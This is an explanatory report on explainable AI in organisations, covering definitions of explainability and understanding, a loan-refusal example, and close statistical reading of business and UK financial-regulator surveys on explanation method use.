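# Explainability reporting in organisations that deploy AI: how common it is and what explanation methods deliver

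## What it means to explain an AI system and to report that you do

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for an AI system's outputs in a form that a particular audience can use. The subject exists because most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data. Programmers wrote the rules of older "expert systems" by hand and could, in principle, point to the rule behind any output. A learned model instead has a large number of numerical settings, called parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted past cases. Nobody wrote down a reason for any of these settings. Research on how to supply such reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI.

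Regulators, customers and company boards now ask for such reasons, and many organisations report taking measures to provide them. The value of these reports depends on what the organisation did and whether anyone learned something from the result.

### A refused loan

Suppose a homeowner applies to a bank for a line of credit secured on her house. The bank feeds her credit history into a model trained on data from earlier borrowers, and the model estimates the probability that she will default. The estimate is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank turns her down.

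In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) built models for this kind of credit, using data released by the scoring company FICO. Their most accurate model, a neural network (many layers of simple calculations with a very large number of parameters), matched FICO's label of who was creditworthy in 74.75% of cases. They then asked what different people would want to know about such a model.

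The data scientist who built an AI system wants to see patterns across the whole dataset in order to build a better system. To show such patterns, Davis and colleagues extracted simple rules. One rule accounted for 70% of the dataset, and two rules accounted for 72%.

The bank's risk officer has to answer for the model internally, and needs reasons for individual scores as well as some assurance about the pattern of scores. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) includes among lenders' needs the ability to identify what drives predictions for individual applicants and for particular groups of applicants.

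Regulators care about whether a model is fair and how it would behave in conditions unlike those it was trained on, so Davis and colleagues offered them a stress test.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. A counterfactual explanation suits her because it states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Davis and colleagues generated suggestions of this kind for 99% of the people in their test data.

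These explanations are not interchangeable. If the bank sent the applicant the rule that accounts for 70% of the dataset, she could not tell whether her case was in the other 30%. The regulator could read a thousand letters to applicants and still not know how the model would behave in a recession.

### The vocabulary

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. US regulatory agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD defines it by whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. The meaning of "interpretability" is even less settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, but they note that the US standards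 body NIST reverses the two.

Transparency is different from explainability. A transparent organisation discloses that it uses an AI system, what the system is for and roughly how it works, and it lets authorised people inspect and reconstruct what happened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of data on AI, uses the term in this sense. A bank that published every parameter of its neural network would be unusually transparent, but the applicant would still not know why she was refused.

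An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Examples are a credit model with two rules and a small decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of if-then questions. Interpretability depends as much on a model's size as on its type. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and although anyone can read a single tree, nobody can usefully read a hundred and follow the vote. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or branching points.

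Beyond that size, organisations turn to post hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a model's output after the fact. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) did this at the Bank of England for a model that predicts mortgage defaults, changing the inputs and measuring how much each one influenced the outputs, without examining the model's inner workings. SHAP, a widely used method, also gives each input a number for its share in the output. If a bank decides by a short list of rules, the rule that an applicant fails is the reason for the refusal. A post hoc explanation is calculated separately from the decision, so it can give the wrong reason.

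Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as which factor counted most against a particular applicant. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as how missed payments affect scores across all applicants. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, and customers want local ones. Local explanations don't simply add up to a global one, because inputs interact. The same missed payment might weigh heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one. A research manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), suggests that the two may also give different kinds of understanding, one of why a particular thing happened and the other of the model as an object.

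### Four ways to report explainability

An organisation that "reports explainability" may have done any of four things, and the word does not reveal which.

An organisation may report its work on explainability by answering a survey question. In the 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index, 23% of respondents said their organisation was actively mitigating the risk of poor explainability. A respondent thinking of a full programme of model testing would count the same as one thinking of a single workshop.

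An organisation may have published a disclosure, such as a passage in its annual report or a document about a particular model. Outsiders can compare this with what other organisations publish, but they see only what the organisation chose or was required to make public.

An organisation may keep internal documentation of its AI systems. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, supervisory guidelines require banks to document each model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Hardly anyone other than validators, auditors and supervisors sees this documentation.

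An explanation may also give reasons to the person affected, as when the bank's letter lists the factors that counted against the applicant. In some places, the law requires lenders to do this.

Percentages for these four practices can't be compared directly to find which is most common, because each has its own base, the group of respondents or cases of which it is a share. Surveys usually count respondents, and studies of disclosure count companies or documents. Organisations produce documentation for each model and give reasons for each decision.

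A bank might use 40 models, document 30 of them, describe two in its annual report, and send reasons only to people its loan model has turned down. This bank would answer yes in a survey asking whether it explains its AI, and it would be included in a count of companies that disclose something. As a share of its models, the figure is 75% for documentation and 5% for disclosure. The share of customers who receive reasons depends on how many of the bank's decisions are made with the loan model, which could be most of them or almost none. All of these figures would be accurate, but there is no way to convert one into another.

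A missing report is also ambiguous, because the company may have extensive documentation that it does not publish. A survey respondent who answers "no", by contrast, has said that no documentation exists. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist.

### What the reader gets

A bank could do all four of these things with an explanation that nobody understood, so explanation as reporting should be distinguished from explanation as understanding. Explanation as reporting is any explanation that someone has produced, recorded or disclosed, regardless of what its reader learns from it. Explanation as understanding leaves its reader better able to predict the system, notice its errors or contest its output. The 99% that Davis and colleagues achieved is a result about reporting, because it is the share of people for whom their method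 produced suggestions.

Official definitions of explainability tend to be closer to reporting than they first appear. Stanford HAI defines it as the "ability to provide understandable, context-appropriate rationale for system outputs", including the key factors behind a decision. In its example, a fraud-detection tool shows investigators the main features behind each alert, while merchants get a plain-language account of why the tool flagged a transaction and what they can do next. Although the rationale must be "understandable", the definition describes an ability of the provider, so a company meets it by having a suitable rationale available, whether or not the merchant learns anything from it. The OECD's wording is more demanding on this point because it emphasises people being able to understand the outcome.

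*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, distinguishes two senses of explanation. An explanation is a product, the answer to a why-question. It is also a social process in which one person transfers enough knowledge to another for them to understand the causes. Organisations can easily count the answers they produce, but someone has to examine the recipients to find out whether the knowledge was transferred.

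One way to examine the recipient of an explanation is to test what they can do. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability and not an experience. A person who understands something can draw correct inferences about it, many of them about what would happen if things were different. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, apply this idea to AI and sort the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Their case is partly pragmatic, since researchers can test an ability but cannot observe a mental picture. The approach has gained support, although the field has not agreed on it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still finds no uniform definition of understanding and adopts the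 one based on abilities.

The bank can test its explanations in three ways. It can give the loan officer some new applications and ask her to predict the model's output for each. It can include a few cases where the model is wrong and see whether she notices. It can also ask the applicant which changes to her circumstances would have led to a different answer.

People can pass one of these tests and fail the others. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 knows one thing that would have changed the outcome, but she still cannot predict the bank's decision on her neighbour's application. A loan officer may predict quite reliably that the model will rate people with short credit histories as risky, yet never notice that the rating is wrong for one of them, a recent immigrant with ample savings. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*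 (Buschmeier, 2023) makes a related distinction between comprehension, knowing that something is so, and enabledness, knowing how to do or decide something. An applicant who wants to reapply needs enabledness at least as much as comprehension.

An older view in philosophy holds that only a true explanation can provide understanding. This conflicts with tests of ability when a post hoc method misdescribes how the model works but readers who rely on it still predict the outputs well. On the abilities view, these readers understand something about the model, whereas the older view attributes their success to luck. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* accepts that knowing how inputs relate to outputs might be enough for most users in many situations. That seems right for the applicant, but it is harder to accept for the risk officer, who has to worry that a false explanation will stop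 predicting the outputs when new kinds of borrower apply.

### How people explain, and how they misjudge what they know

Miller complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though other disciplines had studied the question for decades. He drew four findings from that work. People's why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened instead of another. People usually cite only one or two of many causes, and their selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

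The applicant who received the refusal letter may be asking why the bank refused her when it approved her last year, or why it refused her but approved her sister. These questions have different answers, and a ranked list of twenty factors answers neither. Telling her that people with her profile default more often than average probably won't satisfy her either, unless someone can explain why they do.

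But these findings are about what people seek and accept, and people can readily accept an explanation that isn't much use. A short causal story that fits what the applicant already believes may satisfy her but mislead her. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that a clear explanation can lead people to generalise beyond what it covers. For example, the applicant who reads about the £45,000 may conclude that anyone on £45,000 gets a loan.

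She may not notice this, because people are poor judges of how well they understand things. The classic evidence comes from a series of experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they knew how 48 items worked, including zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly as people went through these steps, and that people were often shocked by their ignorance. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is more specific than general overconfidence, since people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories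 fairly well.

Two of the causes that Keil suggested apply readily to AI. People mistake information they can see for knowledge they have, and they mistake understanding the top level of a system for understanding the levels beneath it. A loan officer with a chart of income, credit history and loan size on her screen could make both mistakes.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion in a very similar setting. They asked people without technical training to act as private lenders on a fictional lending platform. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest of 100 trees and shading, based on SHAP values, that showed how much each input had contributed. The study was run first with 40 participants under supervision and then with 107 crowd workers online. Participants felt they understood the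 model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

That result shows that the participants overrated themselves, though they may still have learned a little from the explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a case of the opposite mismatch, in which explanations that exposed a model's inner workings improved what people could do without significantly changing how well they felt they understood. A bank that wants to know whether its refusal letters work would therefore do better to give readers a task, such as picking out which of several altered applications would succeed, than to ask them whether the letter was clear.

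## What business surveys say about how many organisations act on explainability

McKinsey runs two surveys of companies that cover explainability. The AI Trust Maturity Survey, which supplies the figures in Stanford HAI's AI Index, goes to people involved in governing AI. The State of AI survey is larger and more general, with questions on topics from cost savings to hiring. In the latest overall figure from each, just under 30% of respondents said their organisation was working on explainability. The 2024 figures were much further apart, at 31% and 17%, mostly for reasons that have little to do with what companies were doing.

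### The AI Trust Maturity Survey

The first wave, in 2024, had 759 respondents in more than 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes them as leaders in law, data and AI, engineering, risk, finance and other fields. The second wave ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations. Its respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI labels the waves 2024 and 2025 and notes that the survey has no responses from China.

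Respondents said which of a list of AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which it was actively mitigating. These are the results for six of the risks, as shares of respondents:

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Mitigated, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 55% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 53% | 72% | 61% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57% | 38% | 51% | 40% |
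| Organisational reputation | 45% | 29% | 37% | 22% |
| Explainability | 40% | 31% | 36% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 26% | 30% | 23% |

Someone looking up explainability in the 2026 AI Index will probably read lower figures for mitigation off the chart. The chart lists risks down the side and has two sets of bars, one for relevance and one for mitigation. Reading straight across from "Explainability" gives 26% for 2024 and 23% for 2025. The 23% quoted earlier comes from this reading.

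That reading is almost certainly wrong. Both sets of bars are sorted by size, and 15 risks are very unlikely to rank the same for relevance as for mitigation. Reading across also gives a 2024 mitigation figure for autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, a risk that McKinsey added to the questionnaire only in 2025. The text of Stanford HAI's previous edition put mitigation in 2024 at 31% for explainability and 26% for fairness. In the newer chart, only one bar starts at 31%, and it falls to 29%. The 26% and 23% are the figures for fairness.

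The correction makes explainability look less neglected. For every 100 respondents who called it relevant in 2025, about 81 said their organisation was mitigating it. The equivalent figures are 96 for inaccuracy, 85 for cybersecurity, 78 for intellectual property and 59 for reputation. These ratios are rough, because some people who ticked "mitigated" may not have ticked "relevant". Companies that worry about explainability seem about as likely to act as companies that worry about most other risks. So few act mainly because only 36% consider explainability a relevant risk.

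Whether 36% is worryingly low depends on what the other 64% use AI for. *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey report by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), lists finding and processing information, drafting marketing material and automating customer service among the most common uses. A company that uses AI to draft advertisements can reasonably decide that nobody needs an explanation of the model's word choices. It would be less reasonable for a lender to decide the same about its credit model, but the percentage counts both companies equally.

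### Whether the share fell

The share of respondents whose organisations mitigate explainability risks went from 31% to 29%, which may not reflect a real decline. Two samples would give slightly different percentages even if no company had changed, because they contain different people. The standard way to judge a difference is to calculate how large a gap chance alone would often produce.

For a percentage from a random sample, the typical error depends on the share *p* and the number of respondents *n*. To get the typical error of a difference between two samples, one adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for each of them and takes the square root. With 759 respondents in the first wave and about 500 in the second, this comes to:

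√(0.31 × 0.69 / 759 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 500) ≈ 0.026

The standard error of the difference is 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying it by the conventional 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.2 points, which chance would exceed only one time in twenty. The observed fall was 2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. To distinguish a 2-point fall from chance, McKinsey would have needed roughly 4,000 respondents in each wave.

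The share of respondents who consider explainability relevant fell from 40% to 36%, which is also within the margin of error of about 5.5 points. The share who report mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 points, three times its margin. So there is decent evidence that more of the people McKinsey surveys now report working on inaccuracy, but no good evidence of change in either direction for explainability.

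Even this overstates the survey's reliability, because the formula assumes random samples and these are not random. People who agree to answer questions about AI trust are probably more interested in it than those who decline, which would push the figures up. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

The mix of respondents may also have changed. McKinsey describes those in the first wave by profession and those in the second by their responsibility for AI or expertise in it. If the second wave contained more specialists, the percentages could have moved even if no company had changed what it did. Specialists might know about work that a finance director would not, and they might also be stricter about what counts as mitigation.

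### Why the State of AI survey gave 17%

McKinsey's *Building AI trust* reports that 40% of respondents to the 2024 State of AI survey called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but only 17% said they were working to mitigate it. In that year's trust survey, the same share were concerned about explainability, but the share working to mitigate the risk was nearly twice as large.

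One difference is that the State of AI question covered only generative AI. If a bank has put a lot of effort into explaining its credit model but none into explaining its website chatbot, its risk officer could truthfully answer yes in the trust survey and no in the State of AI survey.

McKinsey's State of AI survey asked about the risks of AI in general until 2023, when it asked about generative AI instead. McKinsey's *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk* reports that the share of respondents managing cybersecurity risks fell from 51% to 38% that year. This drop probably reflects the changed question more than companies giving up on cybersecurity within a year. Cybersecurity Dive described the shares working on generative AI risks as "significantly lower" than the previous year's shares for AI as a whole.

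The respondent base helps to explain the drop. The 2023 answers came from 913 respondents whose organisations had adopted some form of AI. In that year's survey, 55% of all participants reported using AI and 33% reported regular use of generative AI, so around two in five organisations with AI were not regularly using generative AI. Many respondents at those organisations would have had no generative AI risks to manage.

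By 2024 this was a much smaller problem. In the first of that year's two State of AI surveys, 72% of participants reported using AI and 65% reported using generative AI. Most organisations in the base therefore had something to mitigate, so the base can explain only a little of the gap between 17% and 31%.

The choice of respondents may account for some of the rest. The State of AI survey includes people at all levels of an organisation and in every kind of job. A sales manager may not know whether the company's data scientists produce explanations for their models. If "don't know" answers are counted in the total, they lower the percentage as much as "no" answers do.

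In 2025, McKinsey returned to asking about AI in general. Singla and colleagues surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries that summer and put the risk questions to the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI. Their chart appears to show about 28% reporting that their organisations were working to mitigate explainability risks, close to the 29% in the trust survey a few months later. Because the two surveys had quite different respondents, this agreement suggests that the 17% was due more to the narrower question than to the choice of respondents.

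Some of the rise from 17% could still be real. Singla and colleagues compared their results with those from 2022, when the survey last asked about AI in general. Respondents reported managing four risks on average, up from two, and explainability was among the risks that more organisations were working on.

A different choice of base would also have changed McKinsey's figure. About 490 people are 28% of the 1,753 respondents whose organisations use AI, but 25% of all 1,993 participants. A newspaper could report either percentage as the share of companies working on explainability, and the gap between them is larger than the change between the two waves of the trust survey.

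Both figures describe individual respondents, not companies. Of these respondents, 38% work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which very few companies have. McKinsey also weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy to adjust for differences in response rates.

Singla and colleagues also asked which risks had already caused trouble. Explainability came second after inaccuracy, but it was not among the risks that organisations most commonly worked to mitigate. This is odd because respondents were generally more likely to report mitigating risks that had already caused them trouble.

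One possible explanation is that companies don't know how to fix the problem. In the trust survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and the share naming technical limitations rose from 32% to 38%. Stanford HAI reports these answers for responsible AI as a whole, not for explainability specifically. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a "negative consequence" of poor explainability, which could be anything from a regulator's fine to an engineer spending an afternoon working out why a forecast had changed.

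For the newest edition, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. They report on explainability only in a chart that separates 92 "high performers" from 1,429 others. High performers are respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. The team found that high performers work on more risks in general, but with only 92 people in that group, the margin of error on any one percentage is around 10 points.

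The survey by Tinkoff and colleagues offers a starting point for measuring change more reliably, because 552 of its participants had also answered in 2025. The researchers used this group to check that their findings about jobs did not depend on who happened to take part. Following the same people removes much of the noise that makes a fall from 31% to 29% impossible to interpret.

### Asking about particular measures

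"Is your organisation mitigating this risk?" is a vague question, so researchers have tried asking about particular measures instead. A Stanford team worked with the consultancy Accenture on one such survey, the Global State of Responsible AI, using a method from *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel et al., 2024). The second round, in January and February 2025, covered 1,500 organisations in 20 countries and 19 industries, all with revenues of at least $500 million.

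The survey scores each organisation on organisational and operational maturity. Organisational maturity includes whether the chief executive supports responsible AI and whether the company has processes for identifying and monitoring risks. Operational maturity covers safeguards applied to actual systems, such as reducing bias or testing a model against deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI reports that organisational maturity rose notably between 2024 and 2025, while operational maturity lagged behind.

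An explanation method is an operational measure that someone has to run on a particular model. A company can take a single board meeting to adopt a policy that its AI must be explainable, but working out how to explain 40 models takes much longer. A survey about policies will therefore show much more activity than one about models.

The trust survey shows signs of the same thing. The share of respondents whose organisations had no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between the two waves, well outside the margin of error, while mitigation of explainability risks stayed about the same. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group in which 52% of companies practised some responsible AI, though in most cases on a limited scale.

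### Surveys that vendors pay for

Companies that sell AI software also commission surveys, and their results are often more dramatic. In 2025 Harris Poll questioned 812 data leaders for Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and governing AI systems. Of these leaders, 95% could not fully trace AI decisions, and only 19% always required AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, to show their work.

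These results depend heavily on the words "fully" and "always". If 5 of 100 data leaders could trace every decision their systems make, 60 could trace nearly all of them and 35 could trace hardly any, then 95% could not fully trace AI decisions, but 65% could trace all or nearly all of them. Companies that sell software for tracing decisions have a reason to publicise the first figure.

The same applies to "always". A company that requires its agents to show their work when they approve payments, but not when they book meeting rooms, would not be counted in the 19%. Its policy might still be more sensible than that of a company that requires a record of every task but never reads the records.

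Looser wording can raise the figures a survey reports. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, which the software company SAS commissioned. Nearly 90% said that agents played some decision-making role in their organisation, which would presumably include an agent that only decides which customer email to put first. The survey also found that 66% trusted AI agents, compared with about three-quarters for generative AI more broadly, but people can trust a system without having seen any explanation of it.

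Dataiku and SAS could have influenced their surveys' findings without making anything up. A sponsor has a say in what its survey asks and which result goes in the headline, and a company that sells governance software benefits when governance looks inadequate. McKinsey has an interest too, since it advises companies on AI. Its report on the trust survey presents investment in responsible AI as "a key enabler of sustained value creation", based on a correlation between investment and financial benefit. But companies that were already benefiting financially from AI might have had more money to spend on governing it. McKinsey and Stanford HAI do, however, publish figures for a list of risks, which lets readers compare explainability with the others.

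### What a "yes" is worth

Those comparisons are the most reliable findings in the surveys. When 71% of respondents report mitigating inaccuracy risks and 29% report mitigating explainability risks, the same people answered the same question about both, so the two figures share a sample, a base and most of their wording. A bias towards enthusiasts should raise both figures, and only a very unusual bias would produce the 42-point gap between them.

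The 29% is much harder to interpret, because a yes can mean as little as a single workshop. Respondents to McKinsey's surveys also answer for their entire organisation, and may be thinking of the one model they know well when the company has dozens. Financial regulators, such as the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, get closer to what firms actually do by asking in their surveys which explanation methods firms use.

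Many respondents to the trust survey are also assessing their own work. Someone directly responsible for AI governance has a reason to say it is going well, and nobody checks the answer against the company's records.

The survey could also undercount organisations that act on explainability. Its list of risks includes regulatory compliance as a separate item, so a lender that sends reasons to rejected applicants because the law requires it may think of this as compliance work and leave the explainability box unticked.

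An independent measure would show which of these errors is larger. Researchers could, for example, sample the companies that answered, list the models they use for decisions about people, and count how many of those models come with an explanation that someone outside the development team has read. No such count exists on any scale, and Stanford HAI finds that this kind of standardised data is missing. Without it, the share of organisations that take real measures could be well above or well below 29%.

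## What financial regulators' surveys found about methods in use and firms' understanding

Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ask firms for more detail than McKinsey does. The Bank supervises banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat their customers. In their joint surveys on AI, they have asked which explanation methods a firm uses and how well it understands its AI. The question about methods covers explanation as reporting, while the one about understanding comes closer to explanation as understanding, although firms rate themselves. Few other surveys cover both topics for the same firms.

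### Bought systems in the 2026 survey

The regulators published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The survey closed in July, and participation was voluntary, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), which appeared shortly before the closing date. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The share using AI was 86%, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warned that the respondents and the survey's scope had changed between editions.

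Only 24% of firms said they understood in depth the AI systems they get from outside vendors, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in the Financial Times. If both figures are percentages of the same group of firms, at least 5% of firms reported both, because the figures add up to 105%.

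Bought systems have also become more important. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms rated as highly material (those with the largest impact on the business or its customers) rose from 35% to 53%. In 2024, a bought system was about as likely to be highly material as one built in-house, but by 2026 it was nearly 1.8 times as likely. The change in respondents could explain some of this shift, but an 18-point rise is large.

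Thirty-four percent of respondents said limited transparency into external systems constrained their use of them. A bank that builds its own credit model can look up which data went into it and why the developers left out a particular variable. If the bank buys the model, it may receive a score, a user manual and the vendor's assurance that it has tested for bias.

As in the cross-industry surveys, firms were more likely to have AI policies than to report work on actual systems. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

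### What firms said in 2024

The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covers both explanation methods and understanding. It had 118 responses, including 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks. The main results are easy to misread because they have different bases. Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of firms makes this clearer:

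| Answer in 2024 | Base | Share | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at least one explainability method | About 89 firms using AI | 81% | 72 |
| Had "complete understanding" of their AI | About 100 firms using or planning to use AI | 34% | 34 |
| Had only "partial understanding" | About 100 firms using or planning to use AI | 46% | 46 |

The most common methods were feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions (72%), and SHAP (64%). More than half of firms used three or more methods. The 72% and 64% are probably shares of all firms using AI, like the 81%, but the Bank of England does not say so explicitly. If they are shares of only the firms that used some method, about 58% of AI users used feature importance and 52% used SHAP.

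The regulators asked how well each firm understood the AI technologies "implemented in their operations", but the percentages include about 11 firms that were only planning to use AI. It isn't clear what those firms were rating. About 20 firms gave neither of the two answers in the table, and the report does not describe what they said.

Early press coverage did not separate firms using AI from those only planning to use it. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* says that nearly half of the firms already using AI had only a partial understanding of it. That may be true, but the published figures don't establish it. Depending on how the 11 firms planning to use AI answered, the share among users could be anywhere from 39% to 52%.

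Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to third-party models, which they said they understood less completely than models they had developed in-house. In evidence to a House of Commons committee, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England named managers' understanding of AI models as a concern, perhaps especially where third parties provide the models.

In 2024, 34% of firms claimed to understand their AI completely. The 24% from 2026 doesn't show that understanding has fallen since then, because the 2024 figure covers all of a firm's AI, including what it built itself, while the 2026 figure covers only what it bought. The standards also differ, with "complete" understanding in 2024 and "in depth" understanding in 2026. Both results are consistent with the explanation that firms gave in 2024.

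The 2024 figures on methods may also be out of date, because firms have changed the kind of AI they use. In 2024, the most common type was gradient boosting, at 32% of use cases. It combines many small decision trees and works well on tables of data, such as loan applications. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of use cases. By 2026, generative AI, a similar but not identical category, accounted for 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT.

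A method that ranks inputs suits a loan model with 20 inputs, since a loan officer can understand a list headed by income and missed payments. When a chatbot summarises a 30-page contract, the inputs are thousands of words, and ranking them would not show a lawyer whether the summary had left out an important clause. The regulators have been looking at this through their AI Consortium, which brings them together with people from industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that one of the consortium's workshops was on explainability and transparency in generative AI, and that its analysis was nearly complete by June.

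### How far method use and understanding overlap

In 2024, 81% of firms used explanation methods, but only 34% understood their AI completely. These figures only partly support the conclusion that explanation methods don't produce understanding.

Only 34 firms in the whole survey claimed to understand their AI completely. So of the roughly 72 firms that used an explanation method, at least 38 (give or take one or two for rounding), or just over half, did not claim complete understanding. Using an explanation method therefore does not guarantee that a firm will say it understands its AI completely, let alone that it does.

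The published totals also can't be used to tell whether firms that used explanation methods were more likely to claim complete understanding. If all 34 firms that claimed it used a method, then 47% of the 72 method users claimed it and none of the other 28 firms did, which would make the methods look very effective. If all 28 firms without a method claimed it, then only 6 of the 72 method users (8%) did, and the methods would look useless or worse. Neither extreme is likely, but the totals are consistent with both and with everything in between.

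The regulators could narrow this range by publishing a table that splits firms' answers on understanding by whether they used an explainability method. A harder problem would remain, because each firm gave one answer for all of its AI. The median large UK bank reported 39 AI use cases. A bank with that many could run SHAP on the credit and fraud models its own staff built, and also buy a tool for screening job applicants from a vendor who reveals little about it. It would truthfully report that it used an explainability method and that it only partly understood its AI. Those answers would look like evidence against SHAP even if SHAP had helped the bank's data scientists understand the credit model very well.

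This example is plausible because, in 2024, third parties supplied 65% of use cases in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance, about twice their share of all use cases. Firms attributed their partial understanding to models they had bought, so they may often have used explanation methods on different systems from the ones they only partly understood.

Difficulty understanding a model could also lead a firm to use explanation methods. Firms with complicated models have more reason to use these methods, and more reason to admit that they don't fully understand their models. A firm whose only AI is a small decision tree might understand it completely without using any method. Method use and poor understanding would then go together even if every method helped.

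The word "complete" makes the answers even harder to interpret. A careful risk officer might never claim complete understanding of a model made of a hundred decision trees, while a less careful one at another bank might claim it after seeing one chart. The illusion of explanatory depth may also have raised the share of firms claiming complete understanding, since the regulators did not ask them to explain anything. That share could even fall as real understanding rose, if better explanations made firms more aware of what they didn't know.

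Firms did not seem to regard the problem as solved, though. When asked about obstacles to using AI other than regulation, 16% called transparency and explainability a large constraint and another 38% called them a medium one. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 72% held their executive leadership accountable for it, but only 34% claimed to understand it completely. At least 38% had therefore made executives accountable for AI that the firm did not claim to understand completely. Executives are accountable for many things they couldn't explain in detail, so this isn't necessarily negligent, but they do need someone at the firm who can explain the AI.

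A more informative survey would ask about particular systems. Firms already report how many AI use cases they have in each business area, how material these are and whether a third party supplied them. For a few of its most material systems, each firm could also state which explanation method it uses and who reads the results. Regulators could then see whether the gaps in understanding are in the systems with explanations or in those without.

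### Firms and regulators outside Britain

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the 340 firms that answered its question on explanation methods, 50% used them, 27% did not, and 23% were unsure or said the question did not apply.

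The gap between the Cambridge figure of 50% and the British figure of 81% is smaller than it looks. The British figure covers only firms that use AI, while the Cambridge figure seems to include some that do not. Excluding respondents who were unsure or to whom the question did not apply raises the Cambridge share to 65%. More than half of the Cambridge firms were fintechs, companies that build financial services around new technology, whereas more than half of the British firms were banks. British firms were also answering their own regulators, which may have made them more willing to say yes, even though the regulators published only anonymous totals.

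The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also asked vendors how skilled their financial clients were at using explainability tools. Of 131 vendors, 52% said their clients had low expertise or none, and only 7% said it was high. Vendors are not neutral judges, since some of them presumably sell help with these tools, and they gave general impressions of their clients rather than test results. But their answers suggest that one reason a firm might learn little from a method it uses is that its staff can't interpret the charts they produce.

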